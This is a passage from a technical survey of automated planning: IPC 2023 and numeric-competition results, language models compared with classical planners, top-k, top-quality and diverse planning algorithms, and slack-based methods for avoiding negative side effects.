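The agile track had the same problem. Its 2014 score was 1/(1 + log₁₀(T/T*)), where T* was the time of the fastest entrant. If the fastest planner needed 200 seconds, it scored 1, while the current formula would give it 0.07.

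### Results in 2023

The classical tracks in 2023 had 65 entries from 23 teams. All seven domains were new to the competition, and each had the same number of tasks.

| Track | Winner | Close rivals | Baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Ragnarok, 77 | Scorpion, 74; Odin, 73 | Blind search, 50; A* with LM-cut, 34 |
| Satisficing | Scorpion Maidu, 71.86 | Levitron, 71.79; Stone Soup, 70.88 | LAMA, 68.76 |
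| Agile | DecStar, 40.25 | Stone Soup, 37.82 | LAMA's first search, 40.28 |

Scorpion Maidu and Levitron shared the satisficing prize. They came from the same team, and Levitron combines Scorpion Maidu with another planner.

Scores cannot be compared across all three tracks. *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks* (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023) reports that the satisficing and agile tracks used the same tasks, while the optimal track had its own. Ragnarok's score of 77 therefore does not mean that it solved more of the tasks that Scorpion Maidu attempted.

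Blind search, which uses no heuristic, did better than 11 of the 22 entrants in the optimal track and tied with another. One reason was the Rubik's Cube domain, in which the effects of an action depend on the current state. Half of the entrants had little or no support for such effects. Blind search solved 8 Rubik's Cube tasks, and the LM-cut baseline solved none. In the remaining domains, blind search still led LM-cut by 42 to 34, and Ragnarok scored 67. LM-cut did better than blind search in a domain about fitting quantum circuits onto hardware, where it solved 12 tasks and blind search solved 7.

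Optimal planners have improved relative to the blind search baseline. Coles and colleagues report that in 2008 blind search solved one more task than the winner of the optimal track. In 2018, the winner, Delfi1, solved 126 tasks, compared with 84 for blind search.

LAMA's fourth place in the satisficing track is more surprising, because the version used was from 2011. The organizers ran it as a baseline, so it could not win a prize. It had the highest score in Folding, a domain based on protein folding, but fell behind in most of the others.

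No planner did well everywhere. In Labyrinth, based on a board game in which the maze keeps changing, Scorpion Maidu solved nothing. The best planner there scored 14.14 but finished near the bottom overall. In Slitherlink, a logic puzzle, every valid plan is optimal because all plans contain the same steps in different orders, so the satisficing score is the number of tasks solved. Scorpion Maidu solved 6 and LAMA solved 5.

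LAMA's first search and DecStar effectively tied in the agile track. LAMA's first search finished 0.03 points ahead, about what a planner gains by solving one task in 10 seconds instead of 12. DecStar won without having the best score in any domain.

Fišer and Pommerening asked the audience not to treat the winners as the state of the art and everything else as outdated. The results are also hard to interpret because many entries, including Ragnarok, are portfolios, which divide their time among several planning methods, and a portfolio's win does not show which component was responsible. Excluding portfolios would be hard because the term has no clear definition. LAMA, for example, runs several searches with several heuristics, but researchers do not usually call it a portfolio.

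### The numeric competitions of 2023 and 2026

Organizers have also used separate optimal, satisficing and agile tracks for other kinds of planning. In numeric planning, a state can include quantities such as fuel or distance, and an action can require, for example, that x + y is at least 10. Because these quantities can grow without limit, a task can have infinitely many states, and no algorithm can decide in general whether a plan exists.

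The 2023 event included the first competition devoted to numeric planning, with six planners from two teams and the same scoring formulas as the classical tracks. The best entrants clearly improved on the A* baseline in the optimal track, but none beat the greedy best-first search baseline in the satisficing track. That baseline's advantage came from domains in which actions only add or subtract fixed amounts. It solved no tasks in a sailing domain with more complicated arithmetic, where one entrant solved tasks up to the fourteenth.

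The International Planning Competition held another numeric competition in 2026, again with optimal, satisficing and agile tracks. All three tracks included planners from Heidelberg University's *Count Downward* project, which extend abstraction heuristics to numbers. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *GOALS@ICAPS Recap*, the organizers presented the results at ICAPS 2026, the field's main conference.

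### Twenty-five years of planners on the same tasks

LAMA's strong results in 2023 led Lequen and colleagues to ask whether non-optimal planning had made any conceptual progress since 2008. They collected 29 prominent planners from past competitions, repaired the old code where necessary, and ran them on modern computers with 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task. The tasks came from 42 domains used between 1998 and 2018. Many of the original tasks would have been too easy for modern planners, so the team used newer versions with adjusted sizes.

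The table shows the best planner from 1998 and from each later competition that set a new record:

| Competition | Planner | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | BlackBox | 42 |
| 2000 | FF | 537 |
| 2008 | LAMA | 644 |
| 2011 | LAMA, new version | 781 |
| 2014 | Mercury | 819 |
| 2018 | Saarplan | 926 |
| 2023 | Levitron | 953 |

No planner from the next three competitions beat FF, but every competition from 2008 on produced a new leader. Levitron solved 22% more tasks than the 2011 version of LAMA, a much larger lead than in the 2023 satisficing track. The two results come from different domains and measures, so they do not conflict.

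Some old planners still lead in particular domains. System R, from 2000, solved all 30 tasks in Scanalyzer, where almost no other planner solved more than 20. SimPlanner, from 2002, solved about twice as many Satellite tasks as recent planners.

Lequen and colleagues removed action costs so that the oldest planners could take part, and counted only the tasks each planner solved. Their results therefore measure progress in finding plans, but not in finding low-cost ones. Counting solved tasks also disadvantages planners built for another purpose. DecStar, which won the agile track in 2023, omits landmarks to save time. It solved 801 tasks, fewer than Saarplan had in 2018.

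### Language models on competition domains

A language model can also attempt a planning task by reading its description and writing a plan. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared several models with planners in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), and later extended the comparison to models from 2026. They generated 45 new tasks for each of eight domains from the 2023 competition's track for planners that learn, so that the models could not have seen the tasks in training.

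The models had one attempt per task and could not use tools. Each prompt contained the task description, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. A program called VAL checked every plan, and invalid plans counted as failures. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per task.

In a second version of the tasks, Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the names of actions, objects and properties with random strings. This makes no difference to a planner, but it removes clues that a language model might recognize.

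| Planner or model | Solved with ordinary names, of 360 | Solved with random names, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

The best model solved more tasks than the winner of the 2023 satisficing track, and came within three tasks of it when the names were random. The models and planners had different strengths. In Spanner, where an agent has to collect enough spanners to tighten nuts, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks and LAMA solved 15. In Rovers, LAMA solved 34 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16.

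Random names did not fully disguise the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning shows that it often recognized four of the domains from their structure, for example identifying a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid as Sokoban. In the four domains it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer tasks in total than with ordinary names, so familiarity with the domains cannot explain most of its success.

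Many of the models' plans were long. Several had more than 200 actions, and GPT-5 found one with 1,729 in an elevator domain. For comparison, the widely used PlanBench tests include blocks tasks with at most 5 blocks and optimal plans of at most 16 actions. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97% of the PlanBench tasks with or without the help of a planner.

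Corrêa and colleagues also note that the models need more computing resources than the planners. The planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone requires over 1,000 GB of graphics memory.

### How good the models' plans are

Corrêa and colleagues compared the number of tasks solved, so any valid plan counted. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, also examined plan cost, using blocks tasks designed so that a formula gives C*. In most of these tasks, each tower contains at most one block named in the goal. An optimal plan puts everything above those blocks on the table and then builds the goal tower. In one of the simpler tasks, a block with seven blocks stacked above it must go on top of a block with three above it. Moving each of those ten blocks to the table takes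 two actions, and the final move takes two more, so C* is 22.

They compared Gemini 3 Pro with LAMA on four sets of tasks:

| What grows from task to task | Tasks | LAMA solved | Of these, optimal | Gemini solved | Of these, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number and height of towers, and number of goal blocks | 33 | 7 | 6 | 16 | 16 |
| Number of towers, with one goal block in each | 43 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 9 |
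| Height of the towers | 48 | 2 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Number of towers, with two goal blocks in each | 50 | 10 | 5 | 18 | 5 |

Gemini solved more tasks in every set, but Bohnet and colleagues gave the planners only 60 seconds instead of the competition's 30 minutes. The difference was much smaller on Corrêa and colleagues' 45 blocks tasks, where LAMA had the full 30 minutes and solved 28, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 35.

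Bohnet and colleagues describe Gemini as following the optimal cost "with near-perfect precision". That is true of the first and third rows of the table. In the second row, one of its plans had 456 actions when 268 would have been enough. The last row has the tasks that are hardest to solve optimally, because a good plan has to move some goal blocks straight onto the new tower instead of putting them on the table first. Gemini usually missed these direct moves. Of the ten tasks in this set that both solved, LAMA's plan was shorter on two, Gemini's on five, and they tied on three.

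Even when Gemini returned an optimal plan, it did not prove that no shorter one existed. Bohnet and colleagues knew the plan was optimal because they had the formula. Corrêa and colleagues say they know of no method that guarantees an optimal plan purely by generating text, and that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning.

A language model can also write a planner instead of a plan. In *GenePlan* (2026), models from the GPT-4o family produced planners for eight domains through an evolutionary process. On 240 tasks, the planners averaged a C*/C score of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for the Fast Downward planner with 30 minutes per task.

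When a language model writes the plan itself, no search rule determines which valid plan it returns. Bohnet and colleagues asked only for a correct plan in their prompt, although the example they included was optimal. A summary of Gemini's reasoning on the 22-action task nevertheless includes a step to "make sure the plan is optimized". In Corrêa and colleagues' blocks tasks, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal arrangement, which can take many unnecessary actions.

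## Top-k, top-quality and diverse planners

Every track of the competition scores one plan per task. That plan may not suit a user whose preferences are missing from the task description, such as someone who wants the delivery robot to stay out of a busy corridor. Some planners therefore return a set of plans, from which a person or another program picks one.

In top-k planning, the planner must find k plans such that no plan outside the set costs less than a plan in it. If the task has fewer than k plans, the planner must return them all. In top-quality planning, it must find every plan that costs at most q·C*. *Top-Quality Planning* (Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea, 2020) introduced this problem and defines the limit as an absolute cost, but its experiments set it as a multiple of C*. In diverse planning, the planner must find k plans that differ from one another by at least a distance d. Every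 plan may also have to stay within a cost limit.

To apply these definitions to the delivery robot, suppose its five plans consist of these actions:

| Plan | First action | Second action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Depot to corridor, 2 | Main door to office, 8 | 10 |
| B | Depot to corridor, 2 | Side door to office, 9 | 11 |
| C | Depot to courtyard, 5 | Stairs to office, 9 | 14 |
| D | Depot to courtyard, 5 | Ramp to office, 15 | 20 |
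| E | Depot straight to office, 40 | None | 40 |

A common measure of the distance between two plans is 1 minus the fraction of their distinct actions that appear in both. Plans A and B share one of their three distinct actions, so their distance is 2/3. Plans A and C share none, so their distance is 1.

| Request | Sets that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 3 | A, B and C |
| Top-quality, q = 1.5 | A, B and C |
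| Top-quality, q = 1.2 | A and B |
| Diverse, k = 2, d = 0.9 | Any two plans except A with B or C with D |
| Diverse, k = 2, d = 0.9, cost at most 15 | A and C, or B and C |

### Why a set of plans can take more optimization than one

A top-k set always contains an optimal plan because, by definition, no plan outside the set costs less than a plan in it. A top-quality set with q ≥ 1 contains every optimal plan. Either kind of planner becomes an optimal planner if we keep only the lowest-cost plan it returns, so neither problem can be easier than optimal planning.

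A bounded-suboptimal search with w = 1.5 may stop at A, B or C, whichever it finds first. A top-quality planner with q = 1.5 has to find all three and prove that no other plan costs 15 or less. Top-quality planning gets harder as q grows, because there are more plans to find and more of the search space to rule out, whereas bounded-suboptimal search usually gets easier as w grows.

Diverse planning does not require the planner to find every lower-cost plan. With no cost limit, plans D and E are a valid answer, although they leave out all three lower-cost plans. Even with a limit of 15, the planner may return B and C without ever finding A.

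*Symbolic Top-k Planning* (Speck, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2020) examines the complexity of deciding whether a task has at least k plans within a given maximum length. In general this is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single plan. If the maximum length is polynomial in the size of the task, however, the problem is NP-complete for one plan but PP-hard for k plans. PP is a class of problems that depend on how many solutions exist, and researchers believe that its hardest problems are much harder than those in NP.

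### Plans that differ only in order

Many of the plans in a top-k set may be the same for practical purposes. Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea give an example with four packages, three trucks and an airplane. The task has 6,602,112 shortest plans, each with 20 actions, but all of them are reorderings of two plans, which differ in which truck collects the packages in one of the cities. With k set to a million, a top-k planner could return a million reorderings of one plan. To reach a plan with 21 actions, it would first have to list all 6.6 million shortest plans.

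Unordered top-quality planning therefore treats two plans as equivalent if they contain the same actions the same number of times. The planner needs to return only one plan from each group of equivalent plans, so two plans are enough in this example. This suits applications in which the order of actions doesn't matter, but it hides a choice from users who care which package arrives first.

Merging plans that have the same actions helps less in Gripper. With 4 balls there are 384 shortest plans, and two of them have the same actions if each ball travels in the same arm in both. There are 6 ways to assign two balls to each arm, so the plans form 6 groups of 64. With 16 balls, merging still leaves 12,870 groups.

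Plans can also differ only in pointless actions. In Elevators, passengers can board and leave at no cost, so a task can have infinitely many optimal plans. When Speck, Mattmüller and Nebel asked for 10,000 plans for one such task, the shortest had 14 actions and the longest 20,012, and both cost 42. Researchers have defined versions of the problem that leave out plans with loops, or plans that add extra actions to another plan. In *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning*, Katz, Lee and Sohrabi (2024) showed that all these versions fit one definition, in which a planner may omit a plan if the set it returns contains another that dominates it, and that they differ only in what "dominates" means.

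### ForbidIterative: forbid a plan and search again

The simplest way to get several good plans is to find an optimal one, rewrite the task so that this plan no longer works, and repeat. *A Novel Iterative Approach to Top-k Planning* (Katz, Sohrabi and colleagues, 2018) presents ForbidIterative, a planner that does this using an ordinary optimal planner.

Suppose the optimal planner has returned plan A. ForbidIterative adds a variable that records whether the robot has followed plan A exactly so far, and markers that record how far along the plan the robot is. The variable starts as true, becomes false at the first action that departs from plan A, and then stays false. The goal now requires the parcel to be at the office and the variable to be false.

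| Plan | After the first action | After the second action | Reaches the new goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Still following A | At the office, still following A | No |
| B | Still following A | At the office, departed from A | Yes, at cost 11 |
| C | Departed from A | At the office, departed from A | Yes, at cost 14 |
| D | Departed from A | At the office, departed from A | Yes, at cost 20 |
| E | At the office, departed from A | None | Yes, at cost 40 |

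The optimal planner therefore returns plan B. The next round forbids B as well, and the planner returns C, which costs 14. If the user wanted all plans costing at most 12, ForbidIterative can stop here. Plan C is optimal for the task without A and B, so no remaining plan costs less than 14.

The same method can check a set of plans from any source. Katz, Lee and Sohrabi propose forbidding every plan in the set and then certifying that the remaining task has no plan within the limit.

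Each round requires a new optimal search on a slightly larger task. To save rounds, ForbidIterative derives more plans from each plan it finds by reordering actions and swapping interchangeable objects. In Gripper with 4 balls, it can derive all the optimal plans from a single one. It found 10,000 plans for each of the 20 standard Gripper tasks, in about one round on average.

For unordered top-quality planning, the rewritten task counts how often the agent has used each action. For each forbidden plan, a new plan must use some action more often than that plan does. This rules out all reorderings of the forbidden plans without listing them.

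### K*: list the detours from the cheapest route

Dijkstra's algorithm and A* normally discard a costlier route to a state they have already reached. K*, which Aljazzar and Leue published in 2011, keeps these routes as possible detours. In the robot's task, the cheapest routes cost 2 to the corridor, 5 to the courtyard and 10 to the office. K* compares every other way into the office with the cheapest one:

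| Last action | Cost by this route | Extra cost | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side door from the corridor | 2 + 9 = 11 | 1 | B |
| Stairs from the courtyard | 5 + 9 = 14 | 4 | C |
| Ramp from the courtyard | 5 + 15 = 20 | 10 | D |
| Straight from the depot | 0 + 40 = 40 | 30 | E |

A plan with several detours costs C* plus the sum of their extra costs. An algorithm by David Eppstein lists the combinations of detours in order of total cost and needs very little computation for each additional plan.

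The graph of a planning task is too large to build in full, so K* alternates between A*, which explores part of the graph, and Eppstein's algorithm, which lists the paths in that part. K* may return a path only if its cost is no higher than the lowest f-value on A*'s open list. Otherwise, the unexplored part might contain a cheaper plan.

Early planners based on K* performed badly. Lee, Katz and Sohrabi, in *On K∗ Search for Top-k Planning*, traced this partly to the implementation. They simplified the data structures and made K* work with inconsistent heuristics, including LM-cut. K* requires a single goal state, and transforming a task to have one made the heuristic estimates less accurate, so they computed heuristics on the original task instead. With LM-cut, finding 1,000 plans instead of one reduced the number of tasks solved by only 13, so most of the difficulty lay in the optimal search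 for the first plan.

### SymK: keep expanding the same states

SymK uses symbolic search to expand sets of states in order of cost. Speck, Mattmüller and Nebel illustrate it with a Gripper task for which the user wants three plans. The robot has one ball, cannot change rooms without it, and cannot return to the first room.

| Cost | States reached | Plans found |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ball on the floor, first room | |
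| 1 | Ball in hand, first room | |
| 2 | Ball on the floor, first room; ball in hand, second room | |
| 3 | Ball in hand, first room; goal | Pick up, move, put down |
| 4 | Ball on the floor, first room; ball in hand, second room | |
| 5 | Ball in hand, first room; goal | Two plans, each with an extra pick-up and put-down |

An ordinary search would discard the initial state when it came up again at cost 2, but SymK keeps it because discarding it would lose one of the plans of cost 5. Whenever the set of states includes a goal, SymK works backwards through the earlier sets to reconstruct every plan that leads to it.

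In this case, the user gets one useful plan and two with unnecessary actions. All three belong in the top-3 set because every other plan costs at least as much.

### How the planners compare

The table shows how many tasks each planner solved within 30 minutes in comparisons from 2018, 2020 and 2023. The tasks, memory limits and planner versions varied between years, so only numbers from the same year are comparable.

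| Year | Tasks | k | ForbidIterative | K* | SymK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,667 | 1,000 | 574 | | |
| 2018 | 1,667 | 10,000 | 423 | 452 | |
| 2020 | 2,242 | 1 | 1,280 | | 1,293 |
| 2020 | 2,242 | 100 | 1,020 | | 1,282 |
| 2020 | 2,242 | 10,000 | 503 | | 1,232 |
| 2023 | 1,827 | 1,000 | 633 | 921 | 892 |

In 2018, ForbidIterative solved more tasks than K* for k up to 4,320. Its repeated searches take a long time when k is large, while K* and SymK hardly slow down. In 2023, Lee, Katz and Sohrabi reported that their new K* solved more tasks than SymK in total, although SymK did better in 28 domains and K* in 24.

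For top-quality planning, Katz, Sohrabi and Udrea compared their unordered planner with a top-k planner that they stopped once it exceeded the cost limit or had found a million plans. They used 1,797 tasks:

| Cost limit | Top-k planner | Unordered top-quality planner |
|---|---|---|
| C* | 282 | 398 |
| 1.05 × C* | 254 | 353 |
| 1.1 × C* | 199 | 292 |
| 1.2 × C* | 124 | 209 |

Merging reorderings of the same plan helped at every limit, but both planners solved fewer tasks as the limit rose. The unordered planner found all the optimal plans for only 4 of the 20 Gripper tasks, even though ForbidIterative could list 10,000 plans for all 20.

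Speck, Hecher and colleagues (2025), in *Counting and Reasoning with Plans*, took a different approach with a tool called Planalyst. It translates a task into a logical formula whose solutions correspond one-to-one to plans, then converts the formula into a form that makes the solutions quick to count. They tested it on 1,094 tasks in which all actions cost the same, with limits set relative to the best known plan length:

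| Length limit | K* | SymK | Planalyst, counting only | Median number of plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 351 | 309 | 335 | Over 100 |
| 1.2 | 212 | 173 | 251 | Over 100,000 |
| 1.5 | 112 | 91 | 170 | Over 1 million |

K* did best at the tightest limit. At looser limits, some tasks had more than 10^21 plans, too many to list. Planalyst can count these plans without listing them, calculate what share of them contains a given action, and draw one uniformly at random.

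### Making the plans different

Diverse planners do not have to search optimally, which makes them much faster. In *Reshaping Diverse Planning*, Katz and Sohrabi (2020) replaced ForbidIterative's optimal planner with a satisficing one. The resulting planner collects up to 1,000 plans and then picks k of them, starting with a pair that is far apart and repeatedly adding the plan that most increases the diversity of the set.

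Out of 1,276 tasks, this planner found five plans for 1,143 and 1,000 plans for 552. The best results among the older planners tested were 615 and 7 tasks, respectively. These tests set no minimum distance between plans. When Katz and Sohrabi required one, the result depended on how many plans they asked for. The next table uses a minimum distance of 0.5 and compares ForbidIterative with LPG-d, which looks for distant plans during the search.

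| Plans requested | ForbidIterative | LPG-d |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 890 | 652 |
| 10 | 771 | 586 |
| 100 | 213 | 433 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 234 |

ForbidIterative collected at most 2,000 plans in this test, so it seldom had 1,000 that were far enough apart.

The choice of distance also affects which plans the user sees. The measure based on shared actions ignores order and repetition. Another compares the states that two plans pass through, step by step. A third only checks whether one plan is a reordering or a part of the other, so it would count plans A and B as completely different. Behaviour planning, which *From Stories to Cities to Games* (2026) evaluates, instead uses an explicit model of how plans can differ. *Diverse Planning with Simulators via Linear Temporal Logic* (2025) extends diverse planning to tasks given as simulators. How many of these tasks its planner could solve depended mainly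 on the number of plans requested.

### Who chooses from the set

Several documented applications generate plans that nobody intends to execute. In malware detection, for example, a plan can represent a hypothesis about what has happened in a system. Costs reflect how unlikely each event is, so the lowest-cost plans are the most plausible explanations. Top-k and top-quality planning suit this use because leaving out a low-cost plan would mean overlooking a likely explanation.

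The k best plans are often too repetitive for an analyst to read. In *Finding Diverse High-Quality Plans for Hypothesis Generation*, Sohrabi, Riabov and colleagues find the k best plans, group similar ones and present a representative of each group. A related system generates scenarios to help companies manage risks. In the 2018 tests, K* found 10,000 plans for 133 of 200 tasks of this kind and none for the other 67. *Polyscene* (2026) also treats scenario planning as a search for diverse plans within a cost limit, where each plan is a narrative.

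Other programs can also use the set of plans. A goal-recognition program observes some of an agent's actions and infers its goal. If all its test cases come from one planner that returns one plan per task, the program may score well by learning patterns specific to that planner. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) uses SymK to generate several plans per task instead. It calls SymK the state-of-the-art top-k planner, although K* solved more tasks in both the 2023 and 2025 comparisons. Speck, Mattmüller and Nebel mention another use, testing each plan for moral permissibility.

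In all these cases, a person or program outside the planner makes the final choice, using a rule that the planner does not need. If the robot's operator sees plans A, B and C, they may choose C to keep the robot out of the corridor, even though it costs 40% more than the optimal plan. The planner still had to find an optimal plan and prove that it is optimal. If a program takes the lowest-cost plan in the set, the result is the same as with optimal planning.

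A person needs help choosing among millions of plans. Speck, Hecher and colleagues suggest letting the user commit to one action at a time while the tool shows which other actions remain possible. For the robot with a cost limit of 15, choosing the courtyard leaves only plan C, while choosing the corridor leaves both the main door and the side door open as options.

Evidence that users choose better plans when offered a set is harder to find than evidence that planners can produce such sets. *Planning with Partial Preference Models* (2011) argues that plans with very different basic features, such as their actions, will probably also differ in ways that matter to the user but are missing from the planner's model, so the user is more likely to find a plan close to the one they would prefer. Its experiments on diverse sets compare distance measures and test how well the planners scale, but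 do not test whether users end up with better plans.

*Agentic Path Maps* (2026) reviews interfaces in which AI agents offer their users several options. Usually the user chooses among them, but in some systems the agent makes part of the choice by first picking a preferred option to show.

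## Using slack in plan cost to avoid side effects

Suppose one vase stands just inside the office's main door and another stands on the ramp. The delivery robot breaks the first if it follows plan A and the second if it follows plan D. The task description does not mention vases, so the damage adds nothing to the cost of either plan.

| Rule | Highest cost allowed | Accepted plans | Accepted plans that break a vase |
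|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 10 | A | A |
| Budget of 12 | 12 | A, B | A |
| w = 1.5 | 15 | A, B, C | A |
| Budget of 20 | 20 | A, B, C, D | A, D |
| w = 5 | 50 | A, B, C, D, E | A, D |

The cheapest plan, A, breaks a vase, and every cost limit that allows any plan allows A. Lowering the limit excludes the harmless plans B and C before it excludes A, and a high enough limit also allows D. A minimum cost of 11 would exclude A, but there would be no reason to set one without knowing about the vase. Choosing at random between the two plans that cost at most 12 would still break the vase half the time.

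A search that ignores side effects avoids breaking a vase only by luck. In the earlier runs, Potential Search returned plan A with a budget of 12 and plan C with a budget of 14, and plan C happened to be harmless. If the first vase had stood on the stairs instead of by the main door, plan A would have been the harmless one. To avoid damage reliably, a planner needs information about the damage as well as a budget that allows costlier plans.

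### Putting the task first and side effects second

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, give the planner two objectives in a strict order, which makes the method lexicographic. The planner first optimizes the assigned task and then minimizes a penalty for side effects. The slack δ is the most it may lose on the task in order to reduce the penalty. For plans with fixed costs, the method has three steps:

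1. Find the optimal cost C*.
2. Keep every plan with C ≤ C* + δ.
3. Return the plan with the lowest penalty among these, and the cheapest one if several tie.

| Slack δ | Plans within the slack | Plan returned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A, cost 10 |
| 1 | A, B | B, cost 11 |
| 10 | A, B, C, D | B, cost 11 |
| 30 | A, B, C, D, E | B, cost 11 |

A bounded-cost search with a budget of 11 also accepts plans A and B, but it may stop at A. The lexicographic planner must compare them and choose B. It satisfices on plan cost to avoid side effects, which saves no computation because it first optimizes plan cost and then minimizes side effects within the slack.

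If the actions that cause side effects are known, the planner can also calculate how much slack it needs. It solves the task normally, then solves it again with the harmful actions disabled. For the robot, the two plans cost 10 and 11, so a slack of 1 is enough to save the vases. If the second task has no solution, side effects are unavoidable and the user has to choose the slack.

A more common approach is to add the penalty to the cost. If each broken vase adds 50, plan A's total is 60 and plan B's is 11, so the planner again chooses B. If plans B and C were unavailable, this planner would choose plan E, at four times the optimal cost, while the lexicographic planner with a slack of 5 would choose A and break the vase. Saisubramanian and colleagues want to limit how much the agent gives up to avoid side effects, and they designed the method for side effects that are undesirable but not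 safety-critical. In their example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it. If avoiding the rug takes ten times as long, the user may prefer to let the robot dirty it a little.

Their tasks are Markov decision processes, in which an action can have several possible results. The planner therefore computes a policy, which gives an action for every state, and compares expected costs. The framework they use, which Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib published in 2015, enforces the slack at each step instead of comparing whole plans. The agent may take an action only if its expected loss, compared with the best action in that state, is at most η = (1 − γ)δ. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that makes later costs count less. Even if the agent loses η at every step, the total is at most

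η + γη + γ²η + … = η/(1 − γ) = δ.

This guarantees the overall limit but can be very strict. With γ = 0.95, a slack of 1 allows a loss of only 0.05 per step. The side door costs 1 more than the main door in a single step, so this rule would allow plan B only with a slack of at least 20. According to *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), earlier researchers argued that ignoring such limits loses the theoretical guarantee but can still be useful in practice.

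### Learning the penalty from feedback

In practice, the agent usually does not know which of its actions cause side effects. Saisubramanian and colleagues have it collect feedback, train a model that predicts the penalty for each action, and then plan again with the predicted penalties. They compared several kinds of feedback:

| Feedback | How the agent gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random queries | A person gives the exact penalty for randomly chosen actions | People can seldom state exact penalties |
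| Strict approval | A person rejects every randomly chosen action that has a side effect | Treats mild and severe effects alike |
| Lenient approval | A person rejects only actions with severe effects | Teaches nothing about mild effects |
| Corrections | A person watches the agent and replaces unacceptable actions | Needs constant supervision |
| Demonstrations | The agent assumes that its own action is harmful wherever a person acts differently | Covers only the states in the demonstrations |
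| Exploration | The agent tries actions and observes the penalties | Can be unsafe outside a simulator |

They tested these methods on two simulated problems, with five 15 × 15 grids for each. In one, an agent pushed a box across surfaces where it could cause mild damage, with a penalty of 5, or severe damage, with a penalty of 10. In the other, a car drove through puddles. Driving slowly cost 2 per move and driving fast cost 1, but driving fast through a puddle splashed water, with a penalty of 5, or 10 if a pedestrian was nearby.

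Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the side-effect penalty after 500 samples. Corrections needed few samples. More demonstrations did not always reduce the penalty further, but demonstrations were still better than no feedback. A weighted sum of task reward and side effects performed poorly with a learned penalty model, but sometimes came close to the best possible result with a perfect one.

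In most cases where the agent could avoid side effects, the slack it needed was within 15% of the task's expected cost. When Saisubramanian and colleagues varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the calculated amount, the average penalty tended to fall as slack increased, while the cost of the task changed little. Harmless routes therefore added little cost in these grids, which may not be true elsewhere. The experiments also used up to 7,000 queries for a grid with 225 cells, which is a lot for a person to answer.

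*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), the longer version of this research, points out that the planner uses as much of the slack as it needs, even for a tiny improvement. Suppose using the side door scrapes a little paint, with a penalty of 1. With a slack of 4, the robot would choose plan C, with a cost of 14, over plan B, with a cost of 11, to avoid the scrape.

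The agent also learned less well in tests where its description of the world was too coarse. When the description left out the type of surface, the agent could not distinguish a rug from a bare floor, so it received conflicting feedback. The delivery robot could learn to avoid the main door without any concept of a vase, because its model includes the doors. But if somebody moved the vase to the side door, the robot would avoid the wrong door.

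For such cases, they propose that a person change the surroundings instead, for example by removing the rug. The agent plans as usual and shows the person some of its routes, and the person looks for a modest change that reduces the damage without making the task much costlier. If the person moves the vase away from the main door, plan A becomes harmless, so the robot needs no slack.

### Counting changed facts and blocked goals

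Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues (2022), in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects*, brought the problem into classical planning. They define three kinds of side effect:

- **A changed fact.** A true-or-false variable has a different value at the end of the plan than at the start, and the goal did not require the change.
- **A blocked goal.** Another agent could have achieved some goal before the plan, but no longer can.
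- **A blocked plan.** Another agent's existing plan or policy no longer achieves its goal, even if a different one would.

In one example, a robot truck leaves oil on every cell it touches, and animals cannot enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The truck's direct route to a factory blocks all three goals. If the truck cleans at most three cells on the way, it can leave only one goal blocked, though the raccoon has to take a different path to the fountain.

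Klassen and colleagues find such plans by rewriting the task for an ordinary cost-minimizing planner. To minimize changed facts, they set the cost of every original action to 0. After reaching the goal, a plan must check off every fact that the goal does not mention, at a cost of 0 if the fact is unchanged and 1 if it has changed. A minimum-cost plan for the new task therefore changes the fewest of these facts.

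To protect other agents' goals, the new task saves a copy of the state at the end of the plan. The planner must then either find a way for another agent to achieve its goal from that state or incur a penalty. It restores the saved state and does the same for the next goal. To protect existing plans, the method works backwards through each one to find the conditions under which its remaining actions would still succeed.

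They tested the three methods on small tasks in the truck domain and three adapted competition domains. Adding up their results for the ten distinct tasks gives these totals:

| Method | Facts changed | Other agents' plans blocked, of 52 | Other agents' goals blocked, of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Fewest changed facts | 50 | 33 | 4 |
| Fewest blocked plans | | 11 | |
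| Fewest blocked goals | | | 1 |

Minimizing the number of facts a plan changes protected other agents only modestly. In one floor-painting task, it reduced the changed facts from 6 to 2 but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left achievable. Protecting goals directly worked better, but planning took 14 to 97 seconds per task, compared with half a second or less for ordinary planning. Klassen and colleagues caution that the numbers depend heavily on the domain.

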